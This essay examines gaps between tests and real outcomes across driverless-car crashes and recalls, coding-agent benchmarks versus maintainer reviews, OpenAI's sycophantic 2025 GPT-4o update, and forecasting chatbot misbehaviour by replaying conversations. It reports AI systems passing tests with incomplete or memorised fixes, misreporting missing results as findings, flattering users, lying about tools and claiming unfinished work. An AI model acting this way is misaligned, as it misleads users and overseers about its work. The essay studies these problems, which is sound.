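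Driving software predicts an object's path from its recent positions. Someone walking at 1.4 metres per second covers almost six metres in four seconds, so a continuous record of Herzberg's positions would have shown her heading into the car's lane. The software lost that record whenever it reclassified her.

Even when the software had identified the danger, the car did not brake hard. Uber worried about false alarms, so it built in a one-second delay before the car reacted to an emergency. During that second the system could confirm the hazard and the operator could take over. If braking could still prevent a collision after the delay, the car would brake hard. Otherwise it would only sound an alert and slow down gradually. The company also switched off Volvo's automatic emergency braking whenever Uber's computer was driving.

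The delay probably mattered a great deal. At 40 miles an hour, the car was about 21 metres from Herzberg 1.2 seconds before impact. Braking at 7 metres per second squared, which is hard but achievable on a dry road, it would have needed about 23 metres to stop. By this rough calculation, immediate braking would have cut the impact speed to about 10 miles an hour, or somewhat more because brakes take a moment to reach full force.

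The rule for the last second was a requirement gap, because the software followed a specification that called for hard braking to prevent a crash but not to make one less severe. Ignoring people away from crossings was mainly an environment gap, because Uber surely wanted its cars to avoid people wherever they walked but had designed for roads where they used crossings. The changing classifications are harder to categorize. They were an ordinary breach of the specification if Uber had set an accuracy target that the software missed, but restarting the tracking each time the classification changed was part of the design.

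Uber had also assumed that the operator would be watching the road. She was looking down towards the centre console, where she had put her phone, according to NTSB findings quoted by Bus & Motorcoach News. The NTSB named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause and listed Uber's weak safety procedures among the contributing factors. As in Warsaw, the investigators put human error first, although the design left little besides the operator to prevent the crash.

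Fortune reports that Uber told investigators its later software would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. If so, better software could have prevented the crash. But Uber was describing a scenario it already knew about, so its claim is weak evidence of how that software would handle one nobody had foreseen.

### San Francisco, 2023

On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless car owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The car braked, hit her and stopped, but then tried to pull over while she was still underneath, dragging her about six metres. She survived with serious injuries.

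After a collision, Cruise's software was supposed to either keep the car in place or move it out of traffic. Moving makes sense after a minor collision, because a car stopped in a traffic lane can cause another crash. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086*, Cruise described the defect as pulling over "when a pullover is not the desired post-collision response". The software had misclassified the impact as a side collision. The car should have stayed still until someone had found and freed the woman trapped under it.

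By Cruise's account, this was mostly an ordinary failure to meet the specification. The company apparently wanted the car to stay put after a collision like this one, but the collision detector misidentified the type of collision. Cruise's tests had missed the fault, which was also an evaluation gap.

But even a perfect detector might not have prevented this kind of injury. A car that collides with a cyclist from the side can also end up on top of them, so a rule that lets it move after side collisions could cause the same injury. If Cruise had no rule against moving before the system had located everyone involved, its requirements had a gap too. It is unclear from Cruise's public description of the defect whether it had such a rule.

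Cruise estimated that, without a fix, a similar crash with a risk of serious injury might happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Developers could easily drive for years without seeing a fault that rare.

According to NHTSA's closing summary, the agency was investigating whether Cruise's cars took enough care around pedestrians, after two reports of crashes and two public reports of cars encroaching on people in crosswalks. The recall of 950 vehicles was narrower, addressing only what the cars did after a crash.

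California's Department of Motor Vehicles said Cruise had not shown it the part of the video in which the car dragged the woman, while Cruise said it had shown the whole video. Cruise later admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false report about the crash. Regulators can learn about unforeseen situations from crash reports only if the reports are complete.

### Stopped school buses, 2025–2026

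Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, gave its cars two rules that turned out to conflict. The cars were supposed to stop and wait for a school bus with flashing red lights or an extended stop arm, but also to avoid holding up priority vehicles, which included school buses. In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo explains that a car could stop for a bus, calculate that it might be blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to clear the path.

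In August 2025, Waymo released software with a new method of predicting what other road users would do, and it installed the release widely in mid-September. The new predictions led the software to calculate that Waymo's cars were blocking school buses when they had correctly stopped for them. The feature for keeping out of the way of priority vehicles had not caused this problem before. The first case Waymo knows of occurred on 22 September. Between 5 and 17 November, Waymo updated the whole fleet so that waiting for a school bus took priority over keeping out of its way.

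This looks like a requirement gap of the kind that Krentsel and colleagues trace to two conflicting requirements. It was also an ordinary breach, because passing the bus broke the first rule and Waymo's tests of the August release evidently didn't catch it. But once the software predicted that a bus needed room, it could not satisfy both rules, so Waymo specified which one took priority. As with the spoiler lock in Warsaw, the second rule was harmless until an assumption behind it failed.

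Waymo says it validated the update before installing it. On 20 November, Austin ISD, the city's school district, complained in a letter, *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066* (2025), that Waymo cars had illegally passed its buses 19 times since the start of the school year. Five of these violations came after Waymo wrote on 5 November that updates were in place. In one, a student had just crossed in front of the car and was still in the road when it drove past the bus.

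Waymo didn't finish installing the update until 17 November, so some of those five cars may have had the old software, but that can't explain the later violations. The district had counted 24 violations by mid-January, according to School Transportation News. The rate fell from about 1.5 a week in the autumn to about 0.6 a week over the next eight weeks, when the district recorded five more. This is consistent with Waymo's claim of "material improvement", quoted in Fox 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. But schools were closed for part of that time, and the numbers are small enough for chance to matter.

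A fault like this is hard to find by sampling. Waymo told Education Week (2026) that its cars meet school buses thousands of times a week. If 1,000 of those encounters were in Austin, 1.5 violations a week would mean about one violation in every 670 encounters. A test of 200 typical encounters would then show no violations about three times in four.

### A wrong answer from a remote worker

One of the later violations, on 12 January 2026, had a different cause. A Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up students on the other side of the road. The car's system sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives this account in its preliminary findings.

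The software had stopped, asked for help and acted on the answer, presumably as Waymo intended. If the specification covers only the software, this was an environment gap, because its designers assumed that remote workers would answer correctly, but if it covers the whole service, including the people who assist the cars, this was an ordinary breach. NHTSA takes the wider view in its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), where the system under investigation includes anything "on or off the vehicle" that contributes to the driving.

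The incident that led NHTSA to investigate doesn't clearly fit Waymo's explanation either. In Atlanta, a Waymo car came out of a side street to the right of a stopped bus, passed close to students who were getting off, and turned left around the front of the bus. It reached the stop arm, on the far side of the bus, only at the end of the turn. A rule about when to drive on after stopping would not help if the car had failed to recognise from the side that it needed to stop.

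On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a "recall query" into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the 2025 fix was adequate and what caused the later incidents. Most of the violations it identified came after Waymo said the fix was fully installed, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The period after the fix was much longer than the period before, so this doesn't prove that the fix had no effect. According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), NHTSA is keeping the total number of incidents confidential, so outsiders can't calculate incident rates. Waymo says it has had no citations since March.

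The NTSB is still investigating the Austin incidents and has added another, from 25 March, to its investigation, according to Talk1370. The causes of most violations after the fix remain unknown until the agencies report.

### Which standard applies?

Waymo and its critics also disagree about what standard the cars should meet. Before deciding on a recall, Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers improperly pass school buses. Human drivers set a low standard in the January incident, when five other vehicles passed the same bus. Austin's school district wanted Waymo to guarantee that its cars would obey the law.

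Waymo told Fox 7 Austin that it was "invested in demonstrating" better performance around school buses than human-driven vehicles. Koopman, in *The Waymo School Bus Problem*, warns that readers may mistake this for a claim that Waymo's cars already perform better. Waymo also cited a figure of 12 times fewer crashes that injure pedestrians, but that figure covers driving in general, and Koopman is right that it doesn't address the school district's complaint.

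The district asked Waymo to stop operating from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. until it had fixed the problem. Waymo declined, but it has limited its service in another case. In 2026 it recalled software that could let a car enter a closed freeway construction zone and keep driving at speed, and it limited freeway driving while it developed a remedy, according to NHTSA. ISO 21448 includes this kind of restriction among the ways to deal with a known danger. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes another recall that year, which concerned cars that might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on a faster road.

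### Fewer crashes than human drivers

BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that, by Waymo's figures, its cars have 80% fewer crashes that cause injury than human drivers, 91% fewer that cause serious injury and 92% fewer that involve pedestrians. The "12 times fewer" that Waymo's chief safety officer claims in Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) is the same as the last figure, since a 92% reduction leaves about a twelfth.

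A 2025 study by Waymo's researchers compared the crash rates of the company's cars with those of human drivers in the same areas. It covered 56.7 million miles driven with nobody in the driver's seat in Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles and Austin. The cars had fewer injury crashes with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists than human drivers did. The largest reduction, 96%, was in injury crashes between vehicles at intersections.

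The human crash rates in this comparison come mainly from police reports, which miss many minor crashes, so the researchers had to estimate the number missed. Waymo's cars drove mostly on city streets, so the results provide little evidence about freeways. The cars drove too few miles to compare deaths, since American drivers average roughly 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles. Waymo was also assessing its own product. Still, the reductions in crashes are so large that these problems probably don't account for most of the reductions.

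A fleet can be this much safer overall and still be dangerous in a particular situation. Let *w* be the share of human drivers' injury crashes that happen in one situation. Let *a* be the fleet's crash rate in that situation divided by the human rate, and *b* the same ratio everywhere else. If the fleet meets each situation as often as human drivers do, its overall crash rate, as a fraction of the human rate, is

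*wa* + (1 − *w*)*b*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 0.1% of human drivers' injury crashes happen around stopped school buses. If the fleet had ten times the human crash rate around those buses and a fifth of it elsewhere, its overall rate would be 0.001 × 10 + 0.999 × 0.2, or about 0.21 times the human rate. The company could truthfully report 79% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, compared with 80% if it drove as well around buses as elsewhere.

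The real school bus violations had even less effect on the crash figures. Waymo reported no collisions from the behaviour that led to its recall, and crash counts leave out cars that pass a bus without hitting anyone. Violations can reveal a danger before anyone is hurt, but only if someone records them. Austin's school district could count them because its buses carry cameras that film passing cars.

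Cars that share software make more similar mistakes than human drivers do. If one person misunderstands the rule about school buses, other drivers don't pick up the mistake, but a faulty update can introduce it in thousands of cars within weeks. A fix can spread just as quickly.

The cars' average safety still matters when deciding what to do about a fault. If Waymo's cars are much safer than human drivers on most trips, taking them off Austin's roads for eight hours a day could cause more injuries than it prevents, because some passengers would travel in human-driven cars instead. Keeping the cars away from streets where school buses are picking up or dropping off students would remove much of the danger and let the cars keep running elsewhere, provided Waymo knew the bus routes and timetables.

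## Do coding agents that pass the tests do the job?

Before new code is added to a piece of software, someone responsible for the software routinely reads it and decides whether it is good enough to use. This makes it fairly easy to find out whether people would accept the work of coding agents (AI systems that edit files and run programs on their own) and to compare the answer with the agents' test scores.

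### Turning a bug report into tests

SWE-bench Verified was for a long time the standard benchmark for coding agents. Its tasks come from GitHub, a website where programmers share code. A user of a project reports a bug or asks for a feature in an "issue". Someone proposes a change to the code in a "pull request", and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it into the official version. The benchmark's makers collected merged pull requests from 12 open-source projects written in Python, keeping those that resolved an issue and also changed the project's tests. Brand and Denain (2025), in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, explain how each one becomes a task:

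1. The agent receives the text of the issue and the project's code from just before the fix. It doesn't see the tests or the human solution.
2. The agent edits the code.
3. The grader runs "fail-to-pass" tests, which the old code fails and a proper fix should pass.
4. The grader also runs "pass-to-pass" tests, which the old code passes and the new code should still pass.
5. The agent gets credit only if its code passes every test in both sets.

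When OpenAI released the Verified set of 500 tasks in 2024, it wrote that if the fail-to-pass tests pass, "this means the edit solves the issue". The tests are in effect the specification, and a computer can run them without anyone reading the code.

But the programmers who wrote the tests were checking one particular change and knew that a maintainer would read it too, so they had little reason to test for things a maintainer would notice, such as unreadable code or a duplicate of an existing function. The grader also runs only the tests in the files that the original pull request touched. Brand and Denain cite research in which some agents' changes passed those tests but failed others in the project's full suite.

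The tasks also cover a small part of a programmer's work. Reviewers estimated that an experienced engineer who knew the project could finish about 90% of them in under an hour. Nearly half of the tasks come from one project, the web framework Django. A high score is therefore limited evidence of how well an agent would handle larger jobs or a company's private code.

### Would the maintainers merge it?

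METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, compared the test scores with maintainers' decisions. Four maintainers of three of the projects (scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest) reviewed 296 changes by AI agents and 47 by humans, covering 95 tasks. The agents used five models, the oldest being Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest Claude Sonnet 4.5. METR did not tell the reviewers where each change came from. The reviewers either accepted a change or requested revisions, much as they would on GitHub, and gave their main reason whenever they did not accept one.

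Of the AI changes, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. The other 31 had failed, and METR checked whether any of them were good anyway. It found good work in only one of the 27 tasks involved, so it assumed in its main analysis that maintainers would reject every change that failed the tests.

METR used the human changes to measure how consistent maintainers are. The projects had merged all 47, but METR's reviewers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's merge rate by 0.68. For example, if reviewers accepted 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted rate would be 0.34 / 0.68 = 50%. The test scores needed no adjustment, because the human changes all pass the tests.

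On average, the adjusted merge rate was 24.2 percentage points below the test score. Without the adjustment, the difference was 34.9 points. If *A* is the average test score and *M* the average unadjusted merge rate, then

*A* − *M* = 34.9

*A* − *M*/0.68 = 24.2

so *M* is about 23% and *A* about 58%. The agents passed the tests on 58% of tasks, and maintainers would have merged their work on 23%, or 33% after the adjustment.

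The adjustment is rough, partly because it relies on only 47 human changes. The true acceptance rate for human changes could plausibly be anywhere from 55% to 81%, so a raw 34% could be adjusted to anything from 42% to 62%. Dividing by 0.68 also assumes that reviewers sometimes reject good changes but never accept bad ones. If they also accepted 10% of bad changes, a raw 34% would mean that only 41% were good.

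Strict reviewing probably doesn't explain most of the gap. METR also tried a lower bar, counting a change as a success if the reviewer rated it more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. About 85% of the human changes met that bar, but the agents still scored only about half as high as they did on the tests.

METR sorted the rejections by their main reason:

- The change did not resolve the issue, or had bugs.
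- It resolved the issue but broke other code.
- The code was poor, for instance because it was too long or ignored the project's standards.

Newer models improved partly by failing for less serious reasons. From Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Claude Opus 4, the merge rate barely rose, but many changes that would have failed the tests now failed only on code quality. GPT-5 did notably worse on code quality than Anthropic's models.

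If the specification is the text of the issue, a change that passes the tests without resolving the issue shows an evaluation gap, because better tests could have caught it. Rejections for code quality come from a requirement gap, since neither the issue nor the tests cover readability. Code quality matters to a project even when the program runs correctly, because somebody has to maintain the code for years.

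METR also converted the results into "time horizons". A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a human would take, at which the model succeeds half the time.

| Model | Time horizon by the tests | Time horizon by maintainers' decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
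| GPT-5 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

The exact figures are unreliable because many of the tasks take similar amounts of time. METR is confident that the tests greatly overstate the time horizon, but not that the gap is widening. Merge rates rose about 10 points a year more slowly than test scores, but this difference was no longer statistically significant when METR included only models that had been the best of their time.

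METR does not claim that the models couldn't produce mergeable work. Each agent had one attempt, while human programmers usually get comments and revise. METR used a single setup for running the agents and included no model newer than Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025. The reviewers couldn't run the projects' usual automatic checks, and they may have recognised some of the human changes. METR favoured the agents in one way by asking reviewers to overlook missing tests, which real projects often require.

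### Tests that reject good work

Tests can also fail work that does everything the issue asked for. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, partly for this reason. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious flaws in the tests or description for 59.4% of the tasks.

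The most common flaw, in 35.5% of the audited tasks, was a test that required one particular way of writing the fix. In one pylint task, the tests import a function named `get_annotation`. The description doesn't mention that name, so an agent that solves the problem but names the function something else fails. In another 18.8% of tasks, the tests covered behaviour that the description left out. For example, one pull request for the mathematics library SymPy fixed three issues, and the tests check all three, but the benchmark's description gives only one.

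The 59.4% applies only to the tasks OpenAI chose, which a strong model had often failed, and not to the whole benchmark. It amounts to 82 tasks, or 16.4% of the 500. An agent that solved every task except these would score 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, which left little room to measure progress.

Models could still pass some flawed tasks by remembering the answer. The fixes have been public for years, and all three models OpenAI probed, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, could reproduce details of some tasks or their solutions. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one, the tests needed a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue did not require, and the model's written reasoning mentioned that Django had added it around version 4.1. An agent that has seen the answer to such a task can outscore a better programmer.

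The two studies were suited to finding opposite errors. METR mostly reviewed changes that had passed, so it could find bad work that the tests accepted. OpenAI started from tasks that a model had often failed, so it mainly found tests that reject good work. METR's own check found only one case of good work being rejected in 27 tasks, but with so small a sample, the true share could be as high as 19%. The reviewers also applied a different standard, since a maintainer may refuse a change that works.

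Both errors affect the score at once. Let *q* be the share of an agent's changes that are acceptable, *r* the share of acceptable changes that the tests reject, and *a* the share of unacceptable ones that they accept. The agent's score is then

*q*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *q*)*a*

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *r* is 15% and *a* is 30%.

| Changes that are acceptable | Test score |
|---|---|
| 20% | 41% |
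| 50% | 57.5% |
| 90% | 79.5% |

The same tests overstate the ability of weak agents and understate that of strong ones, so a benchmark that overstated what agents could do in 2024 may still understate what they can do in 2026.

In February, OpenAI recommended switching to SWE-Bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. It withdrew that advice after another audit, reported in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Software agents and engineers reviewed the 731 public tasks, and OpenAI estimated that about 30% were broken. Some tests were again too strict. Some prompts omitted requirements that the tests enforced, and others pointed towards the wrong behaviour. Other tests were so weak that an incomplete fix could pass. The engineers judged weak tests to be the main problem in 9.4% of the tasks.

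The best score on those 731 tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that solves all the sound ones scores only 70%, so the top model must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. It may have written incomplete fixes that passed weak tests, guessed what the hidden tests checked for, or seen the answers in training.

### Grading for a merge

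Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, built a benchmark around whether a project's maintainers would merge a change. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version, released in June. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects wrote tasks for their own code and spent more than 40 hours on each task. They also wrote the grading criteria and marked some as "blockers", which a change must meet before they would merge it. A change that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score depends on which of the weighted criteria it meets.

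Some criteria address weaknesses in ordinary tests. If the agent writes its own tests, the grader runs them on the original, faulty code, where they should fail. Another check is for edits to files that the agent had no reason to touch. A language model can adapt the tests to the agent's function names so that good work isn't rejected over a name. Before a task is final, its author checks whether a deliberately bad solution passes and whether a good but unusual one fails.

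One task asks for a single function, `LOG_WARNING()`, that prints every warning in a program. Claude Opus 4.8 used it for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines the old way. The user would see the same text, but if someone later changed the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line would go there. The maintainer made this a blocker. Other maintainers might not, but a test of the program's current output would miss this sort of problem.

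Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), published on 27 October, adds larger tasks and more requirements that the prompt leaves unstated. For instance, a prompt may point to a bug in one part of the code, and the agent should also fix the same bug in a related part. The SymPy tests also required fixes that the description left out, and OpenAI counted that as a flaw. The difference is whether a competent programmer could work out the requirement from the prompt and the code. A careful programmer would look for other copies of a bug but could not infer the name `get_annotation`.

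At launch, Claude Opus 5.5 had the best score, 45.5%, followed by GPT-6 Astra with 42.8%. The extra requirements affected weaker models more. The eight models in Cognition's comparison were within 11 points of each other on the previous version, but were spread over 28 points on the new one.

In November, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the highest score in the comparison Anthropic published in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The share of its changes that clear every blocker is at least 49.1% and probably higher, since a change that clears them all can still lose points on style. The score therefore isn't necessarily the share of changes that maintainers would merge.

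These scores warrant caution. Cognition sells a coding agent, and it keeps the tasks private so that models can't train on them, which also makes the tasks harder for outsiders to check. Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, a review of the previous version, gives the verdict "Not enough info". The standard is also higher than that of real projects. In 80% of the new tasks, Cognition's reference solution differs from the change the project merged, often because reviewers had found faults in the merged change. An agent might therefore fail a task even if its work is as good as the original programmer's.

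### Work that an employer would accept

Epoch AI, which tracks progress in AI, has tested models on its own work, including data analysis, graphic design and research planning. According to Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, the first round, in October 2026, tested six models on 11 tasks. Epoch graded the results against the standard it expects of its staff. A score of 100% would mean it was happy to hand over the task.

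The best models averaged 65%. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) still counts this as a failure, because Epoch would have rejected or sent back every piece of the work if a human had submitted it. The third that the models missed can also be the most important part. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra limited the length of answers so tightly that 22% of its runs produced none. It then reported the missing answers as an important finding about the models it was testing. A programmer who checked only whether the code ran and produced a report would have passed this work.

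In November, Epoch repeated the test with newer models. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of the six met the staff standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 17 points more, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Such an index can hide differences even between the benchmarks it combines. Lee found in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.1 by two points overall but trailed it by three on software engineering.

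Epoch's test comes closer to validation than the coding benchmarks do, because the people who need the work set the standard. But it covers one organisation and few tasks, and the lack of any complete success is partly due to how Epoch chose the tasks. Epoch had dropped a simple chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. If Epoch keeps removing tasks that models have mastered, the remaining ones will always make the models look unready.

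### Would feedback or better instructions close the gap?

METR thinks that better prompts and feedback could resolve many of the problems its reviewers found. This is plausible, especially for code quality, because agents are good at following instructions, and a maintainer who writes "use our existing function" turns an unstated preference into an instruction. The human changes in METR's study had the advantage of feedback, since many pull requests go through rounds of comments before anyone merges them.

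FrontierCode's prompts already tell the agent how to format code, where to put tests and which checks to run, but the best model in June scored only 34.3% on the 100 hardest tasks in the benchmark's first version. This suggests that such general instructions don't cover everything a maintainer wants. Longer instructions would probably help more, but someone has to know what to put in them. In the case of the seed-only key-value store, nobody thought to write down that it had to keep its clients' data.

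None of these studies measured what happens when an agent gets comments and tries again. METR suggests a study comparing how long agents and humans take to produce a finished change, including the reviews. If a review takes 20 minutes and each attempt has a one in three chance of being acceptable, the reviewer will spend an hour on average. That is worthwhile for a job that would take two days by hand, but not for a 15-minute fix. In early 2025, METR found that experienced open-source developers worked more slowly when they used AI, possibly in part because they spent time checking and repairing its output. Today's models should need fewer rounds of review.

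Agents could save some of that time by reviewing their own work, but in Epoch's research tasks, models tended to stay with their first attempt and rated their own output above better work by humans. An agent that does this would approve its own mistakes, so the comments may have to come from a person or a separate checking system.

Better graders make the score more accurate, and developers can also use them to improve an agent's work, but they take a long time to write. At 40 hours each, the 150 tasks in the first version of FrontierCode took at least 6,000 hours, or about three years of full-time work for one person. A company could not spend 40 hours writing criteria for every small bug it wanted an agent to fix. It could instead reuse one set of criteria for all its code and have a maintainer check each change for anything those criteria don't cover.

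## How well do tests of chatbots predict what users will see?

A maintainer can read a coding agent's work before accepting it, but nobody checks a chatbot's reply before the user reads it, so developers have to predict from tests how a new model will behave with millions of people. OpenAI has published a detailed account of a time its tests gave misleading results, and a large study of a way to improve such tests.

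### The flattering update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning that it gave less honest answers in order to please users. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

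OpenAI trains a model like this on large amounts of data, then on examples of ideal replies, and finally by reinforcement learning. In that last stage, the model writes replies to prompts, several "reward signals" score them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The signals include whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, whether users like it, and whether it follows the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave.

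The April update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and newer data, that had each looked beneficial on their own. One of them added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. In its early assessment, OpenAI thought that the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer agreeable replies, so the new signal probably made the model even more agreeable.

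OpenAI ran four kinds of check before the release:

| Check | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Fixed sets of prompts on mathematics, coding, conversation, personality and usefulness | Generally good |
| Expert testing | Staff who know the Model Spec well talk to the model and judge how it behaves | Some felt it was "slightly off" |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus subjects such as suicide and health | Nothing that stopped the release |
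| A/B test | A small number of users try the new version | They seemed to like it |

None of these checks measured sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk and was researching related problems, such as emotional reliance on chatbots, but that research wasn't yet part of the release process. The expert testers didn't name the problem either, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. OpenAI chose to rely on the good test results despite a few people's unease.

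OpenAI spent the two days after the release watching early usage and feedback, and by Sunday 27 April it saw that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

### Real users, wrong measurement

In an A/B test, a developer gives one group of users the new version and compares them with users of the old one. This meets much of what validation requires, because real people ask their own questions in the ordinary product. OpenAI's test failed mainly because it measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two replies, and patterns of use. These indicate whether people like a reply, but people may like a reply that calls their bad business plan brilliant.

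Suppose, with invented numbers, that users describe a bad plan in 5% of conversations. They approve of 90% of replies that endorse the plan and 50% of replies that object to it. In all other conversations, they approve of 80% of replies, whichever version of the chatbot they use.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Bad plans that the model endorses | 20% | 70% |
| Approval in conversations about bad plans | 58% | 78% |
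| Approval in all conversations | 78.9% | 79.9% |

The developer sees approval rise by one point and releases the new version, which endorses a bad plan in 3.5% of all conversations instead of 1%. A bigger A/B test would only measure the one-point rise more precisely. The makers of the algorithm that ranked patients by cost also had accurate data about the right people but measured the wrong thing.

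Another weakness of OpenAI's test was that user feedback had also helped to train the update, so the test was not very independent of the training. A model rewarded in training for thumbs-up ratings will probably earn more of them in a test, whether or not its advice has improved.

All three gaps contributed. The Model Spec discourages sycophancy, so the update broke a written rule that no test covered, which is an evaluation gap. In the A/B test, the goal was user approval, which left out part of what OpenAI wanted. Use had also changed. OpenAI says people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more often than they had a year earlier, and that this had not been a main focus of its safety work. Flattery can do much more harm to someone deciding whether to leave a marriage than to someone who wants a limerick.

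The expert testers came closest to validation, because they compared the model with its intended purpose. OpenAI now thinks it should have listened to them, though that may be easier to see in hindsight. If testers feel that many updates are slightly off and most of those updates turn out fine, one more such comment is weak evidence. OpenAI doesn't report how often updates that felt off to testers turned out fine.

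After the rollback, OpenAI made several changes to its process:

- Problems of behaviour, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, can block a release even if the A/B test looks good.
- Release checks include tests for sycophancy.
- Hands-on testing counts for more, and some updates may first go to volunteers.
- Release notes describe known limitations, even for small updates.

OpenAI also said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. A sycophancy test should catch another flattering model, but it won't detect other problems that nobody has thought to test for.

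### Replaying real conversations

Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe a method that depends less on such foresight. They work at OpenAI, and they see three weaknesses in conventional tests. The tests cover only the problems their writers think of. The prompts are often unusually difficult, so the failure rate on them is not the rate that users will meet. And models can often tell that they are in a test. The alternative is to replay past conversations with the new model:

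1. Take a random sample of messages that users sent to the current model. Keep the conversation up to each message and delete everything after it.
2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the list.
4. Add any new kinds to the list, fix the grading instructions, and measure how often each kind occurs. These rates are the forecast.
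5. After the release, grade real replies in the same way and compare the results with the forecast.

The last step matters because it means that results from real use can show the test was wrong. They could disprove a forecast of 20 cases in every 100,000 replies, but not a benchmark score of 85%, which gives no definite prediction of what users will see.

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases (GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4) between August 2025 and March 2026. They used only the "Thinking" versions of these models and only conversations whose users allow OpenAI to use their data. They left out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and use through other companies' software, so the results say little about those. Another model, GPT-5 Thinking, graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour:

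| Group | Categories |
|---|---|
| Disallowed content (11) | Harassment; hate; extremism; graphic violence; help with violent wrongdoing; help with non-violent wrongdoing; help with self-harm; sexual content; sexual content involving minors; reinforcing delusions; encouraging emotional reliance |
| Misaligned behaviour (9) | Inventing facts; hiding uncertainty; lying about tools; claiming to have finished work it hasn't done; claiming to be working in the background; asking needless questions instead of doing the task; claiming real-world experiences; "calculator hacking"; writing in its reasoning that it is in an evaluation |

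Calculator hacking means using the web browser tool to do a sum while behaving as if the model had searched the web.

Williams and colleagues compared their forecasts with two simpler ones. The first came from OpenAI's existing "Challenging Prompts" tests, which use real prompts that made earlier models misbehave and cover nine of the categories for disallowed content. The second assumed that each kind of misbehaviour would stay as common as it had been with the previous model.

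### Predicting the direction of change

A developer deciding whether to release a model may first want to know which problems will get worse. Across three releases, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases among the categories that Challenging Prompts cover. Replaying conversations correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes (92%), while Challenging Prompts predicted 7 (54%). With smaller changes included, replaying conversations was right in 20 of 27 cases and Challenging Prompts in 16, according to a table by Williams and colleagues.

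The same table shows that three of the six large changes that Challenging Prompts missed concerned extremism. No model had failed any of the extremism prompts, so the tests could not show a change. Without extremism, the scores for large changes are 9 and 7 out of 10, a difference too small to mean much. But the extremism cases are a fair criticism of tests made from old failures, because those tests could not detect that the actual extremism rate rose from about 0.1 to 2 in 100,000 replies between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1.

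The researchers made the GPT-5.4 forecasts before they knew the outcome, but calculated those for earlier models in retrospect. They registered the GPT-5.4 forecasts before the model's release, then improved the method and registered new forecasts on 20 April 2026, the day before anyone on the team looked at the real rates.

### Predicting the rates

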